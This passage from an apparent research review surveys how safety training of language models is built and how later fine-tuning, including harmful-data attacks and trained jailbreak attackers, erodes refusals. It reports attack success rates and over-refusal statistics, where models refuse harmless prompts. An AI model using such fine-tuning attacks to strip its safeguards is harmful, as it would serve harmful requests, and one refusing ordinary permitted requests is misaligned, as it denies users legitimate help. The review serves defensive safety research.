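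A model can also quickly fit data it generated itself. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model trained with DPO on its own pairs. Its training accuracy reached almost 100%, but its behaviour did not change, even on harmful requests from the training set. The check covered only four requests.

Across all the models and sources, Wang and colleagues found that ASR was lowest when the pairs were moderately hard to separate. They suggest that very similar responses carry too little information about safety. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports a worse outcome after applying DPO to pairs in which, for over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals. On the training requests, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's from 74.4% to 33.4%. DPO constrains only the difference between the two log-probabilities, so both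 can fall as long as the rejected one falls further. When two refusals are nearly alike, lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other, and the lost probability may go to compliance.

A developer can get a clearer contrast by having the model write the chosen response under a temporary instruction to refuse. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the Chinese video company Bilibili, with the model's ordinary response as the rejected one. The team had also tried human-written refusals, which had a high perplexity under the model, and found that they made it refuse too often and caused severe forgetting. They report that the model's own refusals caused neither problem, but give no figures for the comparison. Wang and colleagues' models had the opposite problem to over-refusal. Both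 problems could come from learning the chosen author's style, because what else a model learns with that style depends on how often the chosen and rejected authors refuse.

### Ten examples

A model can also learn a surface pattern from ordinary fine-tuning, even though the data has no rejected responses. Xie and colleagues' main method has a model rewrite safety data, but they also trained s1.1-7B on only ten unrewritten examples from each of their three datasets. The table compares the results with those from training on the full datasets of about 1,000 examples. The safety figures are averages over three collections of harmful requests, and the refusal figures are for the harmless XSTest prompts.

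| Training data | Safe responses, ten examples | Safe responses, full set | Harmless prompts refused, ten examples | Harmless prompts refused, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 89.3% | 99.5% | 48.2% | 50.2% |
| STAR-1 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 69.8% | 50.8% |
| R1-ACT | 88.4% | 98.4% | 56.2% | 18.8% |

Before training, the model responded safely to 38.3% of the harmful requests and refused none of the harmless ones. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has. That is plausible, because ten examples can't describe the kinds of harm in 663 test requests, so the model must have known about most of them already.

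But knowing about harm should also help a model recognise harmless requests, and the model did badly at this after training on ten examples. A crude measure of discrimination is the share of harmful prompts handled safely minus the share of harmless prompts refused. The untrained model scores 38 points. After ten examples it scores 41 with DirectRefusal, 28 with STAR-1 and 32 with R1-ACT, so training made the model much more likely to refuse but not much better at deciding when to. Training on the full R1-ACT set raises the score to 80. That set includes 100 harmless requests with the same fixed pattern of reasoning, whereas the ten examples were all harmful.

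The trained models tend to repeat stock refusals, which suggests that they are copying phrases as well as activating existing knowledge. The two could work together. A copied phrase may activate the knowledge, much as base models refused once their response began with an apology. One could test this by training a model on ten harmless requests, such as cooking questions, each paired with a stock refusal. If the model learned to refuse cooking questions as quickly as harmful ones, the fast learning would not be specific to safety.

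The ten-example result can't show durability, because the researchers didn't train these models any further. A small number of examples also doesn't mean a small change to the model, since gentler training on about 1,000 original DirectRefusal examples had left its refusals unchanged.

### The effect of a stock opening

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, isolated the effect of stock phrases. They had a Llama model edit the responses in 256 safety examples into several versions. One version opened with a refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and then explained why, while another kept only the explanation. They trained base models on each version, mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions.

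With the refusal sentence, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Without it, the model answered 71% and still complied with only 2% of the harmful AdvBench requests. Compliance on a second harmful set rose from 2% to 6%, so the model may have become slightly less safe. When the explanations named the requested act, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring to "this type of query", the model answered 80% of the XSTest prompts.

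Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation cut the figure from 71% to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different wordings of the refusal gave 55%. A fixed opening therefore seems to encourage shallow learning regardless of its content. Since the same model edited every version, unfamiliar authorship can't explain the differences. A perplexity filter wouldn't reliably remove the problem, because the reference model may assign the highest probability to a stock refusal.

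### Safe answers that made models less safe

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that a safer model's answers can make another model less safe. The researchers collected responses from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages, fine-tuned three models on them with low-rank adapters, and tested the results on 3,150 other prompts. On the test prompts, o1-mini responded unsafely 3.1% of the time, less often than any of the three models.

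The researchers suspected "boundary answers", which are safe but discuss sensitive material, such as controversial history or an unsafe role-play. An automatic judge classified 33% of o1-mini's responses as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. The researchers then repeated the training on the simple refusals alone.

| Model | Unsafe before | Unsafe, all answers | Unsafe, simple refusals | GSM8K before | GSM8K, all answers | GSM8K, simple refusals |
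|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% | 60.6% | 53.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% | 92.1% | 87.5% | 87.7% |

Llama's small rise with the full data was not statistically significant, but the rises in the other two models persisted across repeated runs. Removing the boundary answers made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, even though o1-mini had written the remaining text. For those two models, the content of the answers mattered more to safety than which model wrote them. A model that learned to engage with risky prompts, but not the judgment that kept o1-mini's own answers safe, would behave much like the ones in the middle of the table.

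The drop in mathematics performance barely changed without the boundary answers, so it seems to have a different cause, possibly unfamiliar style. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers had no comparison group of models trained on their own refusals. Training only on simple refusals could also have made the models safer by making them refuse more requests of all kinds.

### Fixed answers and fresh ones

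If unfamiliar style were the only source of shortcuts, a fixed dataset that the model wrote itself should work as well as on-policy training. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tested this. Their method needs two versions of each prompt, one on which the model behaves well and one on which it tends to misbehave. A frozen copy sees the first version and the model in training sees the second. In fixed-data training, the copy writes responses in advance and the model learns to reproduce them. In On-Policy Consistency Training (OPCT), the model writes its own response y and the copy scores each token, with the difference

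log p(yₜ | harder prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p₀(yₜ | easier prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

as the quantity to reduce. This is close to OPSA, except that the two prompts can differ in other ways than a safety instruction.

The strictest test of generalisation used SAGE-Eval, a set of prompts in which a safe answer depends on a fact the user doesn't mention. One user asks for a snack with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, who could choke on them. During training, the frozen copy had the relevant fact in its prompt. The test facts came from domains not used in training. OPCT did better than fixed-data training on two of three models and about equally well on the third. It also made Llama-3.1-8B somewhat too cautious on harmless prompts, where its score fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

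The jailbreak training used 100 disguised harmful requests. Both methods stopped nearly all ordinary disguised attacks on 100 new requests. The researchers then trained a separate attacker against each defended model. After fixed-data training, these attackers succeeded on about 12% of requests against Qwen3-4B and 4% against Qwen3-8B, compared with 0% and 1% after OPCT. On gpt-oss-20b, the two methods worked about equally well against the attackers, but fixed-data training made the model refuse far more harmless requests. It also reduced the model's accuracy to single digits on three tests of general ability, whereas OPCT preserved much more of that accuracy.

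Training on its own writing didn't protect gpt-oss-20b. The copy wrote its refusals in response to plain harmful requests, but the model then trained on them with disguised requests in the prompt, where the same words may have been much less likely. Repetition could also have played a part, since a model can fit the data from a hundred harmful requests without learning anything subtler than refusing. OPCT sampled new responses at every step, so it could correct the model's current mistakes instead of repeating the same text. It needs a prompt on which the model already behaves well, and Han and colleagues expect the training signal to weaken where no such prompt exists.

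### When the model's own text repeats a habit

Low perplexity removes a shortcut when it makes the good and bad examples differ only in the decision. In a preference pair, this means both responses should come from the model and differ in whether they refuse. In ordinary fine-tuning, the same author should write the refusals and the helpful answers. If the chosen responses are likely under the model and the rejected ones aren't, authorship still predicts the labels, and a low average perplexity for the chosen responses wouldn't reveal the problem.

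Training a model on its own text can't remove a shortcut that comes from the requests. If every request with the word "exploit" gets a refusal, the model can learn to react to the word, whoever wrote the refusals. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) reports signs of this in on-policy reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly and safety came to depend on the formatting tokens around the user's message. Over the next 60 steps, that dependence shrank, but the model refused more and more harmless requests, apparently because they contained sensitive words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close to its maximum, so it provided little signal to correct either habit.

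They trained the model to make the same decision with the formatting hidden. They also found the words that most affected its refusals, had a stronger model such as GPT-4o write harmless requests containing those words, and added helpful answers from DeepSeek-R1. Together, these changes reduced over-refusal by more than 58% and preserved more reasoning ability than standard safety training. The DeepSeek-R1 answers were probably less likely under the trained model than its own would have been, but they covered requests on which its habit gave the wrong result.

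## Fine-tuning attacks after different kinds of safety training

Shang and colleagues tested how well safety survives later fine-tuning after several kinds of safety training. Two of these used responses that the model wrote itself. One produced the most durable safety of any student model in the comparison, but the other did no better than ordinary safety training.

### Two teachers and two sources of responses

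The main experiment used a teacher and a student of the same size. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, received safety training during pretraining. Its developers had rephrased moderately unsafe web documents as safer text and turned the worst ones into refusal dialogues and educational articles. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining.

One copy of the student received only ordinary safety training, on a mixture of instructions and safety examples. Other copies trained on the same mixture, but with most of the weight in their loss on matching a teacher's predictions (distillation). In on-policy distillation, the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied a probability distribution at each token, while in off-policy distillation the teacher wrote the responses. Another copy learned on-policy from a teacher that had received its safety training only after pretraining.

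Every model was then trained for one epoch on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests. It also gives the average accuracy on four tests of general ability, measured before the mathematics training.

| Safety training | ASR before GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
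| On-policy distillation, post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| Off-policy distillation, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| On-policy distillation, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
| The safety-pretrained model, after ordinary safety training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

Safety before the mathematics training was a poor predictor of safety afterwards. Judging from the percentages, the four collections contain about 990 requests in total. The two students of the safety-pretrained teacher differed by only two harmful answers before training on GSM8K, but afterwards one gave about 108 and the other about 35. The three methods that ended between 14% and 16% are too close to rank with confidence.

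Durability required both the safety-pretrained teacher and the student's own (on-policy) responses. The final attack success rate was 5.16% with both, 15.82% with on-policy responses but a different teacher, and 15.47% with the safety-pretrained teacher but responses the student hadn't written.

The second comparison also changed the loss, however. Off-policy distillation used the KL divergence of the teacher from the student, which mainly penalises the student for giving a low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. On-policy distillation used the reverse divergence, which penalises the student for giving a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, such as the next word of a harmful answer. This difference could account for some of the advantage, and running off-policy distillation with the reverse divergence would show how much.

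Perplexity can't explain the first comparison. Both on-policy students trained on text they had just written, so it had low perplexity for both, yet one became about three times as harmful as the other. The difference was in the corrections their teachers supplied. On-policy responses also differ somewhat from low-perplexity safety data, because many of the early ones were presumably harmful, and the student learned from the teacher's corrections to them.

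The results also don't show that the teacher's responses failed because they were unlikely under the student model. Shang and colleagues didn't report perplexity, and the teacher's safety documents came from the same web corpus as the student's pretraining data, so the teacher's writing may have been fairly similar to that data. They attribute the failure to coverage instead. A safe teacher rarely writes the harmful openings that the student would, so its responses contain no corrections for them.

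To support this, they measured how training changed the probability of harmful words at points where the original SmolLM2 would have written them. On-policy distillation lowered these probabilities nearly as much as safety pretraining did, off-policy distillation lowered them much less, and ordinary safety training barely changed them. But the five words they show are ones that both the on-policy student and the safety-pretrained model strongly suppressed, so the measurement is more an illustration of the explanation than a test of it.

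### When the later data is harmful

The advantage of on-policy distillation disappeared once a fifth of the later training data was harmful. In this test, Shang and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and replaced part of GSM8K with unsafe answers from BeaverTails, a set of questions and answers about harmful subjects. They tested the models on 500 other BeaverTails questions with a different automatic judge, so the rates are higher than in the first experiment even where the later data was only math.

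With no harmful data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 21.4% after on-policy distillation and 38.4% after ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful data, it rose to 51.0% and 57.4%, and at 20% and above the two models were about equally unsafe. The safety-pretrained model was much more resistant, with an ASR of 23.2% at 20% harmful data and 40.8% at 40%, so distillation evidently didn't transfer all of its durability to the student.

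Distillation also helped larger students from another family, though less. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B had an ASR of 11.57% with distillation and 18.74% with ordinary safety training, while Llama-3-8B had 11.86% and 16.66%. These models split text into different tokens from the teacher, so the method first has to match up stretches of text. With a cruder matching method, the 3B model's ASR was 23.58%, higher than with ordinary safety training.

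More distillation wasn't always better. When Shang and colleagues dropped the ordinary instructions and safety examples from the 3B model's training, its attack success rate rose by 13.5 points after fine-tuning on GSM8K, instead of 9.9. The ordinary data apparently helped protect the model's safety as well as its general ability.

The method also worked on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that handles images. After training on science questions, its ASR rose from zero to 8.8% with distillation and to 33.3% with ordinary safety training. But neither this experiment nor the one with the Llama students varied the type of teacher or the source of the responses, so they don't show which of the two mattered.

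### Safety data that resembles the later task

Durability may also depend on how the safety data relates to whatever the model learns next. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, tested whether safety data that resembles the later task is easier to undo. They started with 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, each paired with a response from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Appending each prompt and response to the input of a chat model without safety training gave an internal activation f(z) at the last token. They scored each example by

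s(z) = (1/m) · Σⱼ cos( f(z), f(zⱼ) )

where z₁ to zₘ are the examples in the later task. The cosine is 1 when two activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The researchers took the 1,000 or 5,000 highest-scoring examples as the high-similarity group, the same number of lowest-scoring examples as the low-similarity group, and a random group for comparison. They trained a base model on each group mixed with 52,000 ordinary conversations, then fine-tuned it on the later task. The harmful tests used 100 list-format examples or 100 harmful answers. The lists are innocuous, such as tips for staying healthy, but the researchers class them with the harmful data because they damage safety so much. The benign tests used Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, or SAMSum, a set of about 16,000 conversations with summaries.

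The table gives the percentage of harmful responses from Llama-2-13B after later training, with 5,000 safety examples in each group.

| Later data | High similarity | Random | Low similarity | All 7,774 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lists | 70.3 | 69.7 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| 100 harmful answers | 80.7 | 78.3 | 76.3 | 73.3 |
| Alpaca | 52.8 | 53.3 | 48.7 | 38.0 |
| SAMSum | 80.3 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 53.3 |

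The paper's main claim, that harmfulness falls by up to 10.33 percentage points, comes from the SAMSum result. Some of that gap probably existed before the later training. Averaged over the four tasks, the 13B models gave harmful responses 16.7% of the time after high-similarity safety training and 10.3% after low-similarity training. Llama-2-7B gives a cleaner comparison because its two groups started within half a point of each other. After benign training, the gaps were 3 to 7 points, and with about 300 test requests, any one of them could be due to chance.

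The effect's direction is much more consistent than its size. Across five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, low-similarity data gave the safer result in 35 of 36 comparisons with no additional defence. The exception was Llama-2-7B after training on harmful answers. Several gaps were larger than the advertised one, including a 20-point gap for Gemma-2-2B on SAMSum with 1,000 safety examples.

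The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the 13B model was 17 points safer with all 7,774 safety examples than with the 5,000 least similar ones. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, a model with no safety examples gave harmful responses 49.7% of the time, about as often as the low-similarity model. A developer who discarded a third of the safety data to avoid similarity would therefore have made the model less safe.

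Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when safety data resembles later training data, both activate the same internal pathways, so the later training concentrates its updates on the weights that produce refusals. After they trained Llama-2-7B on harmful answers for 15 steps, its answers were harmful 83.3% of the time if its safety data had been high-similarity and 78.0% if it had been low-similarity. This fits their explanation, but they didn't examine which weights changed.

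Similarity scores and perplexity measure different things. Suppose a user asks for five ways to break into a car, and the safety data answers with a refusal that has a perplexity of 1.5 under the reference model. The example might resemble a later dataset of lists and differ sharply from one of chat summaries, but its perplexity would be 1.5 in both cases. In this experiment, the same chat model wrote all the responses, so the groups may have had about the same perplexity despite their different similarity scores, but nobody reports whether they did.

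### Rules for choosing safety examples

Choosing safety data by its similarity to the later task requires knowing that task in advance. Three other methods try to find useful examples in other ways. *Pharmacist* (Liu, Mu and colleagues, 2025) selects examples for safety training before an attack. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) mix a small number of safety examples into the later training.

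| Method | What it favours | When the model sees the safety data | Later data | Was perplexity a baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Examples after which refusals survive a simulated harmful update | Before | Ordinary tasks with 0–30% harmful answers | No |
| DataRx | Requests that the model currently answers unsafely | During | Seven ordinary tasks | No |
| Behaviour-aware sampling, from Pham and colleagues | Refusals of harmful requests, spread over many kinds of harm | During | Ordinary instructions | No |

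Who can use each method depends on when it is applied. A developer can apply Pharmacist before releasing a model, but this doesn't stop an attacker from training the model for longer. The other two methods and Qi and colleagues' loss for protecting the first few tokens work only if whoever runs the later training cooperates.

Pharmacist gives every safety example a weight and adjusts the weights by rehearsing an attack. It updates the model on the weighted examples, takes a step towards harmful answers, and then measures the loss on a separate set of safe responses. In symbols, it looks for the weights w that minimise

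f( θ(w) − α · ∇h(θ(w)) )

where θ(w) is the model after training on the weighted examples, h is its loss on harmful answers, α is the size of the simulated step, and f is the loss on the separate safe responses. Importance weights are meant to match the data to a known mix of requests, whereas these weights are meant to favour whatever lasts.

Liu and colleagues used Pharmacist to select 5,000 of 11,604 safety examples from BeaverTails. They trained Llama-2-7B on these, then on another 1,000 examples, up to 30% of which were harmful. The model gave harmful answers 61.6% of the time on average, compared with 65.1% after random selection and 62.1% with the full dataset. With another safety dataset, which consists of refusals, the corresponding rates were 25.9%, 29.5% and 25.9%. Switching datasets lowered the rate by about 36 percentage points, compared with about 4 for using Pharmacist instead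 of random selection.

Even the 4-point difference is uncertain. At 10% harmful data, the harmful rate was 61.3% at the chosen size of simulated step and 64.3% with the step set to zero. A smaller step than the chosen one gave 65.6%, and a larger one gave 65.9%. The method's advantage is therefore about as large as the variation between neighbouring settings, which makes it weak evidence that rehearsing the attack helps.

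Liu and colleagues also tested the low-similarity rule, and their results seem to contradict those of Hsiung and colleagues. On BeaverTails, models trained on the least similar examples were harmful 76.7% of the time, 12 points worse than with random examples. On the refusal dataset, the rule did as well as random selection. The BeaverTails model was about as harmful when the later training data was all math (76.0%) as when 30% of it was harmful (76.4%), so it may never have learned to refuse much. Liu and colleagues measured harmfulness only after the later training, so their results don't settle this. The least similar examples in a mixed-quality dataset could also be the worst ones. Hsiung and colleagues would have largely avoided this problem because a safety-trained chat model wrote all their responses.

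### Examples the model gets wrong

DataRx looks for safety examples that would change the model's current behavior. It gives each request and response a refusal score, which measures how much closer the model's activations are to those for typical refusals than to those for typical compliance, averaged over all layers. For each safety example, it computes this score with the reference response and with the model's own response to the same request, then ranks examples by the difference.

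A question about defacing Mount Rushmore ranked near the top because the reference response was a refusal, while the model began by calling the question intriguing. A question about robbing the Louvre ranked near the bottom because the model already refused it. Another low-ranked example had a reference response that helped the user slip an insect into someone's food, so the ranking also filters out bad data.

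Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary test that is directly relevant to selecting safety data by perplexity. They divided harmful requests into easy ones that the model already refused and hard ones that it answered unsafely. They paired every request with the same response, "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request." For all three models they tested, mixing the hard requests into the later training gave a lower attack success rate than mixing in the easy ones.

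The responses were worded identically, so their wording can't explain that result. A perplexity cut-off tends to discard short refusals of requests that the model usually answers, so here it would remove the more useful examples. The hard requests might also differ in subject or phrasing, so the result is evidence about which examples such a filter would lose, but it doesn't prove that high perplexity itself protects a model.

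The main experiments fine-tuned three safety-trained models on seven ordinary tasks, including mathematics, medical questions and translation, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table shows the average ASR after fine-tuning. For the self-distilled column, the model rewrote the reference responses in its own way. For the paraphrased column, another model, Llama-2-13B, rewrote the safety data to match the task's format and style.

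| Model and safety dataset | No safety data | Random originals | Self-distilled | Paraphrased | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 21.5% | 20.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 35.4% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B, BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 82.2% | 72.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 12.2% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 20.7% | 9.6% | 4.6% |
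| Mistral-7B, Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 39.9% | 30.1% | 30.0% |

Of the results here, the self-distilled ones come closest to testing low-perplexity safety data under later training, and they are mixed. Rewriting the BeaverTails responses made all three models safer than the original responses did, but rewriting those in Aegis, a better safety dataset, made all three less safe. One plausible reason is that a safety-trained model turns some of BeaverTails' bad answers into refusals but softens some of Aegis's good ones.

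Familiar wording evidently didn't guarantee durable safety. But Zhang and colleagues didn't measure the perplexity of the rewritten responses, and rewriting may have changed which requests were refused as well as how the refusals were worded. A cleaner test, which none of the studies here ran, would train two copies of a model on refusals to the same requests, using refusals that are likely under the reference model for one copy and unlikely for the other. It would stop safety training for each copy at the same ASR, then train both further on the same data.

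Paraphrasing the safety data to match the task did better than self-distillation in all six comparisons. Hsiung and colleagues found that similarity to the later task makes safety fragile, but their safety data came before the task rather than alongside it. Earlier examples that resemble the task may be easy to overwrite, while examples included alongside it can teach the model to keep refusing in the format it is learning.

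DataRx's lead over random selection on BeaverTails comes partly from discarding bad answers, since it considers only refusals of harmful requests. Compared with a fairer baseline that takes refusals evenly from each category of harm, DataRx's average ASR was 9 to 14 points lower on BeaverTails and 1 to 3 points lower on Aegis. Zhang and colleagues also tried ranking examples by the reference response alone. In all six cases, this was less safe than ranking them by the difference between the reference response and the model's own answer, so it helps to know where the model fails as well as which responses are good refusals.

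### Refusals spread over many harms

That fairer comparison method came from earlier work by Pham and colleagues. In their own experiments, they added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. They sorted the examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. When they added 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Using such refusals and covering the categories of harm evenly usually worked better than choosing examples at random.

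With 150 carefully selected safety examples, Llama 2 7B scored 1.19 on a harm scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.48 with 150 random examples and 2.37 with no safety data. On a separate set of adversarial requests, the attack success rate was 20.4% with selected examples and 27.4% with random ones. The advantage shrank with more data, and at 1,000 examples the harm scores were 0.53 and 0.57. Careful selection matters most when only a few examples can be used, since a large random sample will usually cover the main harms.

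The main model in these experiments was apparently a base model without earlier safety training. If so, the added examples taught it to refuse rather than preserving an existing habit, despite the paper's title. Pham and colleagues also tested Llama-3-Instruct, which has had safety training. With 100 examples, its harm score was 0.70 after their method and 0.83 after random selection, so the benefit isn't limited to base models.

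Both methods that mix in safety data have a drawback. Pham and colleagues found that models refused harmless requests more often as they added safety examples, and Zhang and colleagues saw a similar trade-off as the share of safety data grew. A low ASR after later training might therefore be partly due to the model refusing more requests of every kind.

### How likely the later data is

The perplexity of the later fine-tuning data is a separate variable from that of the safety data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied it by changing the source of the answers to the same general questions. Measured with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the median perplexity was 1.32 for the model's own answers, 2.60 for answers from other models of similar size and 7.04 for human answers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave the same order, with medians of 1.21, 2.11 and 5.44.

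After fine-tuning the models on these ordinary answers, the researchers asked them harmful questions, with and without jailbreak prompts. Both human-written and machine-written data could weaken the models' safeguards, but the human-written data also tended to lower the quality of their responses, while the machine-written data tended to preserve it. The machine-written data, which had lower perplexity, could therefore produce a more dangerous model that answers harmful questions well.

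Besides differing in perplexity, the machine-written answers were about three times as long as the human ones and less varied in vocabulary. The number and size of the models that supplied the answers also affected safety. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of perplexity, but they are evidence against assuming that later data is harmless because the model assigns it high probability.

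The likelihood of the tokens at a few positions may matter more than the average over the whole answer, as with the unlikely openings in the summarisation data that Qi and colleagues used. Later fine-tuning data with a high overall perplexity could do less damage than the summarisation data if its answers open the way the model's own would.

When the later fine-tuning data is harmful, the safety training determines how low a probability the model gives to the answers in it. The two-token example used earlier to explain gradients shows why a lower probability offers little protection. A harmful opening with a probability of 1% becomes more likely than not after three training steps, and if better safety training has cut that probability to 0.01%, it takes five. The hundredfold reduction adds only two steps because each step on an unlikely token is close to the maximum size. Real models have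 many tokens and shared weights, so these step counts don't apply to them, but the example is consistent with how models with near-zero ASRs can lose their safety quickly.

Benign data contains no harmful answers to learn from, so its effect on safety needs another explanation. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing it, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* proposes. This would also fit the results of *Any-Depth Alignment*.

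If fine-tuning breaks the link between recognizing harm and refusing, that would help explain why DataRx could limit the damage with one safety example per hundred. Reconnecting existing knowledge to a refusal should take less data than teaching a model what is harmful. A broken link might also explain why the student's alignment was durable in Shang and colleagues' experiment, if correcting its own harmful continuations tied recognition to refusal at more points in a response. Both explanations remain conjectures because neither group measured the link before and after the later training.
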